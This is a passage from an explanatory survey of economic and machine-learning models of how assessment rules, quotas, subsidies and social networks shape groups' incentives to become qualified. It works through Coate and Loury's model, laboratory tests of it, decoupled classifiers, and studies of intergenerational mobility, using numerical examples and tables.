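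An example with the earlier scores, which run from 0 to 1, shows this. Suppose promotion is worth 1, and training costs are spread evenly from 0 to 0.7 in A and from 0 to 0.8 in B. Employers set standards of 0.35 for A and 0.40 for B, and 65% of A and 60% of B train. Then a modest programme, which requires only a smaller gap in promotion rates, leads employers to raise A's standard to 0.36 and lower B's to 0.38. The gap in promotion rates narrows from 7 points to 5, but the gap in qualifications widens from 5 points to 7.

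Both standards were already below the peak at 0.5, so the stricter standard for A encourages its workers to train, while the more lenient standard for B discourages its workers. If both standards had been above the peak, a small programme would have narrowed both gaps. Predicting the effect of preferences therefore requires knowing which side of the peak an employer's standard is on, and this can't be determined from promotion rates alone.

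### Paying workers or paying employers

Coate and Loury also compare a subsidy to employers for each worker they promote from B with a bonus to each worker from B who gets promoted. Neither requires more information than the mandate, since both depend only on who gets the job. A direct subsidy for training would easily break the stereotype, but they rule it out because a regulator can't readily observe how hard someone studied.

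It matters whether the government pays employers or workers, because equal-pay laws stop them from sharing the money through wages. In many other markets, the price adjusts, so paying the buyer has the same effect as paying the seller.

If B starts with a strict standard and some qualified workers, a small payment of either kind helps. Employers relax the standard, more workers train, and employers relax it further. But a small payment can't remove the stereotype, and the share of B workers who train falls again when the payment ends. Large payments have very different effects depending on who gets them.

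In the earlier example, 70% of A and 20% of B are qualified. A bonus of 0.3 raises the value of training in B from 0.32 to about 0.42, which is enough for workers with a training cost of 0.4 to train. Then 70% of B trains, employers lower their standard for B to match A's, and the groups stay equal even if the bonus ends.

A subsidy of 0.25 to employers also raises B's qualified share to 70% at first, by lowering the standard from 0.8 to about 0.7. But once employers see that 70% of B is qualified, the subsidy leads them to lower the standard to about 0.2. Training is then worth only 0.33, and B's qualified share falls back to 20%. If the subsidy continues, the share keeps alternating between 70% and 20%.

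Coate and Loury prove that no employer subsidy can remove the stereotype if A's standard is on the lenient side of the peak. If employers thought equally well of both groups, the subsidy would make them more lenient with B than with A, and fewer of B's workers would train. A worker bonus avoids this problem because it makes training more valuable at any standard. They therefore think rewarding workers directly is generally more reliable than paying or forcing employers to promote them.

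They make an exception for the case where employers promote nobody from B. Even a huge bonus then has no effect, because B's workers see no chance of earning it. An employer subsidy smaller than the loss on an unqualified worker also changes nothing, and with a larger one, employers would promote everybody in B, so nobody in B would train. They conclude that a mandate seems to be the only way to make progress in this case. Their advice also assumes that both groups' test scores are equally informative.

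### Wages that change, and groups that compete

Without a mandate, nothing that happens to B in this model affects A, so A's workers would have no reason to object if B's workers all began to train. Fang and Moro point out that real groups often have conflicting interests, and describe a 2004 model by Moro and Norman that explains why.

In that model, firms need people in both jobs and compete for workers, so wages depend on how scarce each kind of worker is. When more of A's workers train, skilled workers become less scarce, and pay in the demanding job falls relative to the basic one. Employers also raise the standard for B because A now has better candidates. Both changes give B's workers less reason to train. The groups can end up specialising in different jobs even if there is only one equilibrium in which they behave alike.

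B's workers then can't catch up by training at the same rate as A's. If both groups trained at that rate, there would be more skilled workers, pay for skilled work would fall, and training that much would no longer be worthwhile. A also benefits from B's position, because A's skilled workers earn more when many others do basic work. Fang and Moro add that such an extreme division is harder to sustain when the disadvantaged group is large, since firms would have too many basic workers and would start to promote some of them. They suggest that this may explain why a minority might use the law to keep a majority at a disadvantage, as in South Africa under apartheid.

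Variable wages also change the effects of a mandate. In Coate and Loury's model, the pay for each job is fixed, so a mandate can't lower what B's workers earn in a given job. Moro and Norman's 2003 model lets firms adjust pay. To meet the quota, firms promote some workers from B who are unlikely to be qualified, and pay them accordingly. Firms can then pay B's workers in the basic job less than those workers produce, while paying A's workers in the same job more. The lower pay gives B's workers a stronger reason to train, but unless that effect is large, they earn less on average than they would without the mandate.

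As in Coate and Loury's model, the mandate may or may not make the groups equal. In Moro and Norman's version with variable wages, a fairly simple remedy is to combine the quota with a rule that both groups must receive the same average pay in each job. Fang and Moro doubt that this rule would be easy to apply in a more complicated economy. But the harm to B's pay depends on whether employers can pay the groups differently for the same job, so it is less of a concern where equal-pay laws work well.

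Preferences can also weaken the incentive to train if they give people access to jobs where skill doesn't matter. Fang and Norman (2006) modelled this to explain a pattern in Malaysia. From 1970, the government largely reserved well-paid public jobs for Malays, yet the wage gap between Malays and the Chinese minority seemed to stop narrowing or even to widen. In the model, public employers pay everyone the same wage. A better chance of such a job makes training less worthwhile, so private employers expect less of the whole group and pay all its members less. If private employers judge skill poorly, and public pay is above the best private wage but not too far above it, the favoured group can end up poorer than the group shut out of public jobs. The model is only one possible explanation of the Malaysian figures.

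### Tests in the laboratory

Researchers can rarely observe what employers believe or what workers expect, so some have tested Coate and Loury's predictions in the laboratory. In *Experimenting with Affirmative Action*, Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008) had people play workers facing computerised employers. The results largely matched the model when it predicted that a quota would make the groups equal, but not when it predicted a patronising equilibrium.

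An earlier version of the study, *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action* (Carlin, Kidd and Pot, 2007), reports that people trained more than the model predicted. It attributes this to a certainty effect, people's tendency to put extra value on a sure outcome. Under a patronising policy, training makes promotion certain, so people may train even when they have a high chance of promotion without it.

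*Implementation and removal of an affirmative-action quota* (Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd, 2013) added a case in which the model predicts that a quota makes group B less qualified, and tested what happens when the quota ends. Ninety students at Deakin University in Melbourne all played workers from group B, while a computer played the employers and group A. The instructions called the experiment an investment game and didn't mention discrimination or quotas.

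In each round, a participant learned the cost of investing, a random number from 0 to 100 points, and decided whether to pay it. The computer then drew ten test results and job assignments based on that decision. A good job earned 150 points and a basic one 50. After a practice round, participants played ten rounds without a quota. They then had another practice round, 15 rounds with a quota, and ten more after the quota ended. They noticed the changes only through their chances of getting the good job.

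The table shows the percentage who invested. The first column gives the rates at which employers initially believed A and B to be qualified.

| Initial beliefs (A, B) | Before: predicted | Before: observed | Quota: predicted | Quota: observed | After: predicted | After: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 10% | 10 | 45.0 | 40 | 50.9 | 40 | 48.0 |
| 80%, 10% | 10 | 41.0 | 20 | 35.6 | 10 | 31.0 |
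| 80%, 40% | 40 | 59.0 | 20 | 45.8 | 40 | 48.3 |

Participants invested more than predicted in every case, by 8 to 35 percentage points. They invested less often when the cost was higher, but unlike the model's workers, they did not switch at a clear threshold.

The evidence on whether a quota discourages training is mixed. In the last row, where the model predicts a fall of 20 points, investment fell by 13 points on average. It fell from 63% in the last three rounds before the quota to 38% in the last three under it. But investment tended to decline over time in all three groups, perhaps because participants were learning or losing interest. After allowing for this trend, Feltovich and colleagues found no significant effect of the quota in the last row and an increase in the other two. Everyone went through the three stages in the same order, so it is hard to separate the effect of the quota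 from that of time.

As the model predicts, ending the quota had no significant effect in the first row and raised investment in the last row. In the middle row, the model predicts a fall, but investment rose for a while. Feltovich and colleagues conclude that the model predicts the direction of changes fairly well but predicts levels poorly. Given the mixed results, even their conclusion about direction seems somewhat generous.

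The high levels of investment may matter more than the changes. Feltovich and colleagues suggest that participants may have been too optimistic or tried harder because they knew researchers were watching. If real workers also invest more than the model predicts, employers might give up a negative stereotype that would last in the model. In the first row, 45% of participants invested before there was any quota, more than the 40% assumed for group A. Employers who learned from experience would have had no reason to keep treating B more strictly, but the computer was programmed to apply the strict standard until the quota began.

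These experiments test only the workers' half of the model. A patronising equilibrium also requires employers to meet a quota by promoting people they know are unqualified, and in the laboratory a computer did this automatically.

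## One assessment rule for groups whose qualifications show differently

Coate and Loury thought the simplest remedy for a negative stereotype would be to treat workers with the same score alike. This works in their model because a given score means the same thing in both groups. In practice, the same score often means different things in different groups. For example, recommendation letters tend to describe competent men and women differently, and richer students can afford more of the activities that impress a college. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) extends the model to such cases. The institution in this version can use many measurements instead of one score, but it applies the same assessment rule to everybody. Each round, it updates the rule to the one that earns it the most on the current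 population. A new set of people then decides whether to train.

People train if

reward × (true positive rate − false positive rate) > cost of training.

The true positive rate is the share of a group's qualified people whom the rule accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of its unqualified people whom the rule accepts. The difference between the two rates is how much training raises a person's chance of acceptance. One rule can produce different rates in the two groups, and so give them different incentives to train.

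Suppose the reward is 0.8 and training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups. If one rule classifies everybody correctly, training raises the chance of acceptance from zero to 100% and so is worth 0.8. Therefore 80% of each group trains, and no rule could lead more people to train. Liu, Wilson and colleagues prove that this is the only equilibrium in which anyone is qualified. Small errors do little harm, because their theorem for a single group implies that if some rule misclassifies at most 1% of qualified and 1% of unqualified people, and the institution's gains and losses are equal, a group that starts with between 10% and 90% of its members qualified ends with at least 72% qualified.

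### Two perfect rules, 45 degrees apart

Problems arise when each group has its own perfect rule but the two rules differ. Suppose a chart shows each applicant's written test score on one axis and interview score on the other. In each group, a straight line through the centre separates qualified people from unqualified ones. The written test is more informative in group A and the interview in group B, so B's line is turned 45 degrees from A's. Scores follow bell curves that spread people evenly in every direction on each side of the line.

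The institution has to choose one line for both groups. If it uses A's line, it makes no mistakes in A. In B, that line excludes 45 of the 180 degrees that qualified people occupy, so the institution rejects 25% of them and accepts 25% of the unqualified people. Training raises a B member's chance of acceptance from 25% to 75%, which is worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, so only 40% of B's members train.

In the table, the groups are the same size. The institution gains 2 from each qualified person it accepts and loses 1 on each unqualified person it accepts. Profit is per 100 people in each group, after people have responded to the rule.

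| Rule | Misjudged in A | Misjudged in B | q_A | q_B | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's line for everyone | 0% | 25% | 80% | 40% | 205 |
| B's line for everyone | 25% | 0% | 40% | 80% | 205 |
| Line halfway between | 12.5% | 12.5% | 60% | 60% | 200 |
| Each group's own line | 0% | 0% | 80% | 80% | 320 |

The first two outcomes are stable. Suppose A starts at 60% and B at 50%. The institution loses 2 when it rejects a qualified person and 1 when it accepts an unqualified one, so its average loss per error is 1.6 in A and 1.5 in B. Turning the line towards B's would remove errors in B but add just as many in A, where the average loss is greater. The institution therefore uses A's line, and the rates move to 80% and 40% in one round. The loss per error in A is now even greater relative to B, so the institution has no reason to change. If B had started slightly ahead, B would have ended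 up with 80%.

Equality at 60% is an equilibrium only in a weak sense. When the groups are equally qualified, errors cost the same in both, so the institution earns the same profit from any line between A's and B's. The groups stay equal only if it chooses the line exactly halfway between them. If q_A then rises to 60.1% by chance, or the institution merely measures it as 60.1%, the best rule moves to A's line. The institution also earns more once the groups are unequal, so it has no financial reason to make them equal again.

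A more general theory of retraining helps to explain this. *Performative Prediction* (2020) proves that a repeatedly retrained model settles at a unique stable point if the institution's losses are mathematically well behaved and the population responds weakly enough to changes in the model. One requirement is that losses curve upwards around the best choice, so that a small change in the data moves that choice only slightly. In the 45-degree example, losses rise in a straight line as the rule turns, so a tiny change in the data can swing the rule from one end to the other. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, notes that retraining is not guaranteed to settle if any of the conditions fails. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can settle and still be unfair, with much lower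 accuracy for one group than for another, and that common fairness mechanisms can disrupt stability.

Liu, Wilson and colleagues don't analyse fairness rules, but equal opportunity would work rather well in this example. The most profitable single line that satisfies it is halfway between A's and B's, whatever the current qualification rates. Both groups would reach 60% after one round and stay there. But A's rate would be 20 points lower than in the outcome that favours it, and both groups' rates would be 20 points lower than separate rules could achieve.

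### Why retraining can go round in circles

The outcome changes if the institution loses more by accepting an unqualified person than it gains by accepting a qualified one, as is usual in lending. Suppose it now gains 1 and loses 2. With 60% of A and 50% of B qualified, the average loss from misjudging a person is 1.4 in A and 1.5 in B, so the institution adopts B's line. In the next round 80% of B trains but only 40% of A. Errors in A now lead to the larger loss, so the institution switches to A's line, and the rates reverse. Liu, Wilson and colleagues prove that this alternation continues indefinitely. Each group averages 60% over time, but a measurement taken in a single round would show one group 40 points ahead of the other.

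These swings are so large because nobody keeps a qualification from one round to the next, so everybody decides again each time. If only a tenth of each group were replaced each round, the gap would swing by about two points in either direction and both groups would stay close to 60%, which is near enough to equality in practice. Slower turnover would not help in the earlier case, where true positives earn more than false positives cost, because the leading group would still get the rule that suits it.

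### A score that understates one group

A single test score can also produce unequal outcomes. In an article for Microsoft Research, Lydia Liu imagines a university that admits students by their scores on the SAT, an American admission test. Qualified students score above 1,200 in one group and above 1,500 in the other. The university starts with a cut-off of 1,400, which excludes some qualified students from the first group. Fewer people in that group then think it is worth becoming qualified, so the next year there are fewer qualified applicants with scores between 1,200 and 1,500. The university then raises its cut-off to 1,500, which discourages the first group further.

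The paper works through a similar case with scores from 0 to 1 and a reward of 0.6. Qualified people score above 0.8 in group A but above 0.4 in group B, whose scores are understated. A cut-off of 0.8 classifies everyone in A correctly but accepts only a third of B's qualified people, and it leads to qualification rates of 60% in A and 20% in B. A cut-off of 0.4 classifies everyone in B correctly but also accepts half of A's unqualified people, and the rates become 30% in A and 60% in B. Both outcomes are stable. A cut-off near 0.57 would equalise the rates at about 43%, but this balance is again unstable.

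The size of the reward also affects which cut-off can last. Below about 0.55, only the higher one can, and above about 0.69, only the lower one can. More people choose to qualify when the reward is larger, so more of those with scores between 0.4 and 0.8 are worth accepting. Raising the reward could therefore move the university to the lower cut-off, which suits B, but A would then fall behind.

### Separate rules for each group

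The obvious remedy is decoupling, using a separate assessment rule for each group. In the 45-degree example, it raises both groups' qualification rates to 80% and the institution's profit from 205 to 320. Liu, Wilson and colleagues prove that if each group has a perfect rule, decoupling leads both to the best attainable rate. Neither group then ends up less qualified than at any equilibrium under a shared rule, and at least one ends up more qualified if no shared rule is perfect. An institution would want to decouple for the profit alone, but it may lack data on group membership, or the law may bar it from using that data.

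Most real assessments are imperfect even within a group, and separate rules can then keep a group's qualification rate low if it starts low. In the employers' example from the previous section, separate standards of 0.3 and 0.8 keep the groups at 70% and 20% qualified indefinitely.

Suppose those employers must use one standard and A makes up 80% of workers. Overall, 60% of workers are then qualified, so the most profitable shared standard is 0.4. That standard makes training worth 0.48, which is enough to bring both groups to 70% qualified, whereas separate standards would have kept B at 20%.

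But a shared rule can also lower the share of A that is qualified. If A makes up 10% of workers in the same example, 25% of all workers are qualified, and employers set a shared standard of 0.75. Training is then worth 0.375, less than the 0.4 it costs half of each group, so A's qualified share falls to B's level of 20%. The shared rule raises B's share only if A makes up more than about 15% of workers. Whether decoupling helps therefore depends on how well each group's own rule works, where the groups start and how large they are.

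### Cheaper training

Separate rules also can't equalise groups whose training costs differ. Suppose costs in B are spread evenly between 0 and 2.5, perhaps because its members have to borrow at high interest, while costs in A still run from 0 to 1. In the 45-degree example, with a gain of 2 and a loss of 1, B's rate is only 32% even when the institution uses B's own line. A's rate under that line is 40%, so A is still ahead and the institution switches back to A's line. The only lasting outcome is 80% for A and 16% for B, even if B started ahead.

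The table shows how subsidies that lower B's highest cost would change this. In the shared-rule column, A is ahead when the subsidy begins.

| B's highest training cost | q_A and q_B, shared rule | q_A and q_B, separate rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (no subsidy) | 80%, 16% | 80%, 32% |
| 1.6 (partial subsidy) | 80%, 25% | 80%, 50% |
| 1 (same costs as A) | 80%, 40% | 80%, 80% |

Subsidies raise q_B in both columns, but only a full subsidy combined with separate rules makes the groups equal. Under a shared rule, A still has the higher qualification rate, so the institution keeps using A's line. The partial subsidy makes a second outcome possible, in which the institution uses B's line and the rates are 40% for A and 50% for B. However, B's rate would have to pass A's before the institution adopted that line. Liu, Wilson and colleagues warn that a subsidy can leave the advantaged group worse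 off in this way. They still consider the new outcomes fairer, because without the subsidy A always ends up with the higher rate.

They also prove that when no rule is perfect, a subsidy still creates a new equilibrium with a higher qualification rate than the old one, but the group won't necessarily reach it. The subsidy also has to pay for real skills, because help with test preparation, which raises scores but leaves qualifications unchanged, can harm the group it is meant to help.

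An institution could raise the reward for accepted members of B instead of lowering B's costs, like the worker bonus that Coate and Loury favoured. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) proposes a two-step scheme. First, the institution uses a separate rule for each group, with some decisions made at random, so that both groups have the same true and false positive rates. Then it sets a different reward for each group so that the same share of each chooses to qualify. In one example, 50% of A and 16% of B would qualify with no reward. Rewarding only B, by the right amount, raises its share to 50%.

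Penn and Patty prove that if B's costs are higher across the whole range, equal rewards can't produce equal qualification rates once the error rates match. In the table's first row, with separate rules, accepted members of B would need a reward of 2 instead of 0.8 to raise the group's qualification rate to 80%. The institution would then attach different consequences to the same decision, which is itself a form of unequal treatment. Penn and Patty leave open whether this is justified. Equal rewards can equalise qualification rates if the two cost distributions cross, for instance because A's costs vary more widely. In one example, a large reward for everyone brings both groups to 84%.

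### The credit-score simulation

To study imperfect rules with more realistic scores, Liu, Wilson and colleagues used the 2003 credit scores from the earlier lending simulations. They fitted smooth curves to the scores of people who repaid and people who defaulted, separately for Asian, Black, Hispanic and white borrowers. The two curves overlap considerably in every group, so no lending rule is close to perfect. In the simulation, people decide whether to pay for something, such as job training, that would enable them to repay. People who pay for it always repay their loans, and everyone else defaults.

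When training costs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, decoupling raised the final qualification rates of white and Asian borrowers and lowered those of Black and Hispanic borrowers, in each case by less than three percentage points.

Decoupling had much larger effects when costs clustered around two values. These runs included only Asian and Hispanic borrowers. Liu, Wilson and colleagues chose cost values of around 0.57 and 0.74 in one run and around 0.57 and 0.63 in the other, so that one group would have several stable qualification rates under separate rules. If the initial qualification rate was too low or too high, one of the groups ended up far less qualified than under a shared rule. Because they picked the costs to produce this result, the runs show that it is possible with real score distributions, but not that it is likely to happen to borrowers.

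In the subsidy experiment, the average training cost was 0.6 for every group except Black borrowers, whose average varied. Lowering their average cost at first raised their qualification rate under both shared and separate rules. Large subsidies reduced the rates of other groups, and when the average cost for Black borrowers fell below 0.35, their own final rate also began to drop. At 0.30, under separate rules, their rate kept cycling instead of settling, so the reported figure is an average over the cycle. A likely reason is that the lender became too lenient once most of the group was qualified, much as employers did under Coate and Loury's employer subsidy.

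The scores are real, but the costs, the reward and the borrowers' responses are assumptions. Liu, Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that their model may not suit lending, because a recession can make a business owner default however much they have invested in their skills. They write that testing the model on a real application would require randomised trials.

### What the institution knows and whether it looks ahead

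In the model, the institution knows every group's true and false positive rates exactly, but real institutions usually see outcomes only for the people they accept. When the institution uses A's line in the 45-degree example, it accepts 45 of every 100 people in B, 30 of whom are qualified. It rejects another 10 qualified people and never learns that they were qualified. Judging only from the people it accepted, it would estimate that 67% of B is qualified, when the true rate is 40%. It could in principle correct this error by accepting a few people at random and adjusting its estimates, but Liu, Wilson and colleagues consider the problem serious in practice.

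Their institution also takes the current population as given each time it retrains. An institution that anticipated people's responses might choose a different rule, though not always a more equal one. Suppose it had to commit to a single line in the 45-degree example. With a gain of 2 and a loss of 1, it would still prefer A's or B's line, either of which earns 205, to the halfway line, which earns 200. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 2, it would choose the halfway line, which earns 85, over the other two, which earn 80 each. The groups would then stay equal at 60% instead of cycling endlessly.

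Somerstep, Sun and Ritov (2024), in *Learning In Reverse Causal Strategic Environments With Ramifications on Two Sided Markets*, study employer foresight in Coate and Loury's original model, where employers can set a separate standard for each group. An employer that only reacts may accept everybody if it loses nothing by hiring unqualified workers, and then nobody trains. An employer that looks ahead keeps a standard that makes training worthwhile. They prove that if a test separates qualified from unqualified workers very well and the reward is high enough, an employer with foresight brings both groups to nearly the same qualification rate, while one that only reacts can leave a large gap.

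This advantage disappeared in their simulations of a more complicated labour market, in which employers compete over wages and the groups' prospects affect each other. Employers with foresight usually still had more skilled workers, but the gap between the groups was about as large as with employers that only reacted. Workers were also worse off on average.

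## Imitation, segregated networks and inherited wealth

The workers in Coate and Loury's model know how much training would improve their chances, and each decides alone whether to train. In practice, people learn much of this from others. A student whose older cousins went to college knows roughly what college requires and what it is worth, and may have parents who can pay for it. When qualifications depend on family and friends, two groups can stay unequal even if an institution treats them identically.

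### Copying what works

In *Unintended Selection*, Raab and Liu (2021) model isolated communities whose residents apply for loans at the same bank. The bank sets one cut-off score for everybody to maximise its profit on the whole population. The distribution of scores depends only on whether people are qualified, not on which community they live in. Residents copy neighbours who seem to be doing well, rather than calculating whether becoming creditworthy is worthwhile. Someone may build up a credit history because a friend did so, got a loan and now runs a thriving business, but may not bother if several neighbours got loans without being creditworthy and did well by speculating.

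Copying of this kind leads to the replicator equation, which comes from the study of evolution:

next q = q × W1 / (q × W1 + (1 − q) × W0).

W1 is the average success of qualified people, and W0 is the average success of unqualified people. Both averages include people who don't get loans. The denominator is the average success of the whole group, so q rises when qualified people do better than average.

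The equation is easier to follow in terms of odds, the number of qualified people for each unqualified one. Each round multiplies a group's odds by W1/W0, which is the same for both groups because they face the same cut-off. If q_A is 60% and q_B is 30%, A's odds are 1.5 and B's are 0.43. A's odds are therefore 3.5 times B's, and this ratio stays the same after any number of rounds.

The gap can therefore close only if nearly everybody in both groups becomes qualified or nearly everybody becomes unqualified, as Raab and Liu prove. In their main simulation, the population settles in between because unqualified people who get a loan have a success of 5.5, compared with 1 for qualified borrowers. When many people are qualified, the bank lowers its cut-off, more unqualified people get loans, and others copy them. When few are qualified, the bank becomes strict and being unqualified becomes less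 attractive. With two equally large groups, the equations give an average qualification rate of about 43%. Groups that start at 60% and 30% end at about 58% and 28%.

The single cut-off satisfies equal opportunity throughout, as well as equalised odds, a stricter rule that also requires unqualified people to have the same chance of acceptance in both groups. A bank could comply with both rules forever without narrowing the gap. Lowering the cut-off for everyone would help only temporarily, because the groups drift back to their old rates once the bank restores the original one.

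Raab and Liu compared this bank with three others in simulations:

| Policy | B's cut-off compared with A's | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Lower | Patronising equilibrium, with B less qualified |
| One cut-off for everyone | Same | Gap persists |
| Most profitable cut-off for each group | Higher | Groups become equal |
| Feedback controller | Slightly higher | Groups become equal |

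The feedback controller starts from the shared cut-off and adjusts it for each group according to the current gap. With two groups, it raises B's cut-off by

strength × (q_A − q_B) × A's share of the population / (q_B × (1 − q_B)),

where "strength" is a number the designer chooses. It lowers A's cut-off by the corresponding amount, so that the average qualification rate stays about the same while the gap shrinks.

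Group B catches up under a stricter standard because the strictness hurts unqualified people more than qualified ones, as it does in Coate and Loury's model when standards are too lenient. Demographic parity does the opposite. Setting the most profitable cut-off for each group equalises the groups because each moves separately to the same level, 43% qualified. With other success values, there can also be a lower, unstable level, and a group that started below it would end up with no qualified people under separate cut-offs.

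Raab and Liu consider the assumption of complete isolation between groups the weakest part of their model. They conjecture that even fairly weak copying between groups would eventually make them equal under a single cut-off. They also warn that the relevant groups are networks of people who learn from each other, which may not match categories such as race or sex.

### Role models and unequal effort

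Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi (2019), in *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies*, model people who can copy anyone but find it harder to copy achievements that are rare in their own group. They measure effort by how far a person has to climb in their own group's ranking. If studying ten hours a week puts a student at the 60th percentile in group A but at the 90th in group B, the median student has to pass 10% of the group to reach that level in A and 40% in B. Each person copies the role model who offers the largest reward after subtracting the effort, but only if the result is positive.

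The reward is a better prediction from the institution's model, so it depends on which characteristics the model uses. Heidari and colleagues tested this with data published in 2008 on 649 students at two Portuguese secondary schools. They trained two models to predict final grades on a scale from 0 to 20, and both were wrong by about two points on average. The first model used only characteristics that students could change. The second also used fixed characteristics, such as parents' education, and gave study time about a quarter as much weight as the first did. The difference between men and women in what they could gain from their best role model was 0.04 under the first model and 0.53 under the second. Common fairness measures based on prediction errors differed little between the two models.

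Heidari and colleagues added a fairness constraint to a simple prediction model and simulated how students would respond. A weak constraint made women's characteristics less clustered, meaning that women were less concentrated among people with similar study habits and other changeable traits. A strong constraint made those characteristics more clustered than at the start. The researchers suggest that a favourable prediction has two opposing effects. A woman who receives one has less reason to improve, but other women can see someone like them succeeding and may copy her.

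The simulation covers one round of responses in a small dataset and involved no real students. Two groups could also specialise in different skills and be equally well qualified, so clustering does not necessarily mean a gap in qualification rates. The result is mainly useful as a warning that a fairness rule can have opposite effects depending on how strongly it is applied.

In *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026) looked for unequal effort in a sample of 9,195 American mortgages from 2018. About 93% of both women and men avoided serious default, and their average credit scores were 743 and 744. But the women reported lower incomes, averaging about $88,000 compared with $131,000 for the men. Fang and colleagues trained a model to predict repayment and calculated how much each refused applicant would have to change to be approved, giving more weight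 to changes that are harder to make.

Refused women needed more effort than refused men, even when the model approved both groups at nearly the same rate. The size of the difference is uncertain. On one measure, which runs from 0 to 1, the distance between the two distributions averaged 0.125, with a standard deviation of 0.093 across five runs.

Fang and colleagues then penalised the model for the gap in average effort. At the strongest setting, this reduced the gap by about 60%, with little loss of accuracy and somewhat lower profit. A second version counted only the changes applicants make directly, so if a higher income also improves someone's debt ratio, the better ratio does not count as extra effort. This version cut the gap by more than 90%, but its predictions were less accurate and the lender's expected losses rose.

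The gap in average effort can shrink without making it easier for anyone to get a loan. The average covers only refused applicants, so a lender can lower a group's figure by refusing more people close to the cut-off. Fang and colleagues suggest that their first version may have become stricter with such applicants. The data also contain only loans that lenders made, so the "refused" applicants are borrowers whom the new model would have turned down, and nobody observed them trying to improve.

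One of these borrowers had a credit score of 662, an income of $92,000 and a loan of $205,000. The model generated five ways to get approved, each requiring roughly equal effort. One was to raise the credit score by 14 points, earn about $7,000 more and reduce debt slightly. All five also required a co-borrower, who may be hard to find for someone whose family and friends have little money.

### How much the groups mix

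*Group Inequality* (Bowles, Loury and Sethi, 2014) models societies in which groups are partly segregated. Employers can see who is skilled, and they pay equally skilled people the same wage whichever group they belong to. Ability has the same distribution in both groups. But training costs less for people who know more skilled people, perhaps because they get better advice and more help.

A fraction η of each person's contacts comes from their own group, and the rest come from the population as a whole. If η is 1 the groups are fully segregated, and if it is 0 they mix completely. The share of skilled people among A's contacts then exceeds the share among B's by η × (q_A − q_B). Both groups face the same wages, so these contacts are the only reason they train at different rates. When the groups are nearly equal,

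next gap = η × peer effect × gap,

where the peer effect is the number of percentage points by which training rises when the share of skilled contacts rises by one point. Equality is stable if η times the peer effect is below 1, and unstable if it is above 1.

For example, if the peer effect is 1.5, equality is stable when η is below two-thirds. When η is 0.6, a small gap shrinks by 10% each generation. When η is 0.8, it grows by 20%, so a small chance difference can lead to a lasting division between groups that were equal in every respect.

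The sizes of the groups don't affect this condition, but they matter when groups that are already unequal begin to mix. Suppose wages are fixed and the share of a group that trains is 3c² − 2c³, where c is the share of skilled people among its members' contacts. At first everybody in A is skilled and nobody in B is. These invented figures show where the groups end up:

| B's share of the population | η | q_A eventually | q_B eventually |
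|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.9 | 99.7% | 2% |
| 30% | 0.8 | 100% | 100% |
| 70% | 0.9 | 98% | 0.3% |
| 70% | 0.8 | 0% | 0% |

With an η of 0.9, the groups stay unequal whichever is larger. A little more mixing makes them equal, at a level that depends on which is larger. If B is small, its members gain enough skilled contacts to catch up, but if B is large, A's members lose so many that they stop training too. The example is extreme because wages don't rise when skilled people become scarce, but Bowles, Loury and Sethi conclude more generally that integration can raise skills in both groups when the disadvantaged group is small and lower them in both when it is large. In the credit-score and quota models, by contrast, demographic parity was more likely to harm B when B was small.

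A rule requiring employers to treat equally skilled people alike would change nothing here, because they already do. A quota could place unskilled members of B in skilled jobs, but it would not lower the next generation's training costs, because those depend on knowing skilled people. To make equality stable, a policy would have to change who knows whom or make training less dependent on contacts.

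### Opportunities that move families up

Heidari and Kleinberg (2021), in *Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility*, ask how a society should distribute scarce opportunities, such as college places, if it cares only about how many people succeed. Groups A and B are social classes in this model, so families can move between them. Ability is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both classes. A student from B who gets a place succeeds with probability s × ability, and a student from A with probability s × ability + h, where h is the head start from an advantaged background. If a student from B succeeds, the family joins A, and the next generation has the head start.

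A society that considered only the present generation would use one cut-off and offer places to the people most likely to succeed. A society that also values later generations has a reason to favour B, since a successful student from B increases the number of promising candidates in future. Heidari and Kleinberg prove that the best policy favours B as long as B's share of the population is above

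1 − (c × s / 2h) × (1 + √(1 + 2hd/(1 − d))).

Here c is the share of the population that can get a place, and d is the value of a success one generation later relative to a success now. The tipping point is zero if the formula gives a negative number, and it can't be higher than 1 − c.

Suppose s is 0.6, h is 0.4 and d is 0.8. The tipping point then depends on the number of places:

| Places, as a share of the population | B's share at which preference ends |
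|---|---|
| 10% | 77% |
| 30% | 31% |
| 50% | 0% |

With places for 10%, the best applicant from B has a 60% chance of success at the tipping point, while the weakest successful applicant from A has a 74% chance. Moving one more family into A is worth about 0.23 future successes, after discounting. A 60% chance of moving a family adds about 14 points to the value of admitting the applicant from B, just enough to match the applicant from A. Above the tipping point, group A is smaller and has fewer strong candidates, so admitting the best people from B is worthwhile.

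Heidari and Kleinberg call the preference temporary when the tipping point is above zero, because society can return to a single cut-off once B has shrunk to that level. But when there are places for only 10% of the population, no one from B can meet that cut-off, so the 77% of the population still in B has no further access to these places. When places are plentiful or the head start is small, the preference continues in every generation and B shrinks towards zero.

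Even then, the policy does not produce social equality. The average chance of success in A always exceeds that in B by the full head start, so the gap between q_A and q_B never changes. Inequality declines because fewer people are born into B.

These results assume that families don't lose an advantaged position more easily than a disadvantaged one. If they do, everyone eventually drifts into B unless the society keeps offering places. Heidari and Kleinberg simulated this case and found that the best policy can depend sharply on the starting point. When B was very large at the start, extensive preferences weren't worthwhile, and the best policy kept roughly 60–80% of the population in B. When A was large enough, stronger preferences were worthwhile and reduced B to below about 30%. The model also assumes that the society knows every applicant's exact chance of success, which no real admissions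 office does.

### Wealth that raises test scores

*Wealth Dynamics Over Generations* (Acharya, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, 2022) models a less far-sighted university that considers only the current applicants. It sees a test score that reflects both talent and wealth, since richer students can pay for more preparation. The university may also value wealth itself, for instance because rich families pay full fees and make donations. Talent has the same distribution in groups A and B, but A starts out richer. The university knows each group's average wealth and uses it when interpreting scores.

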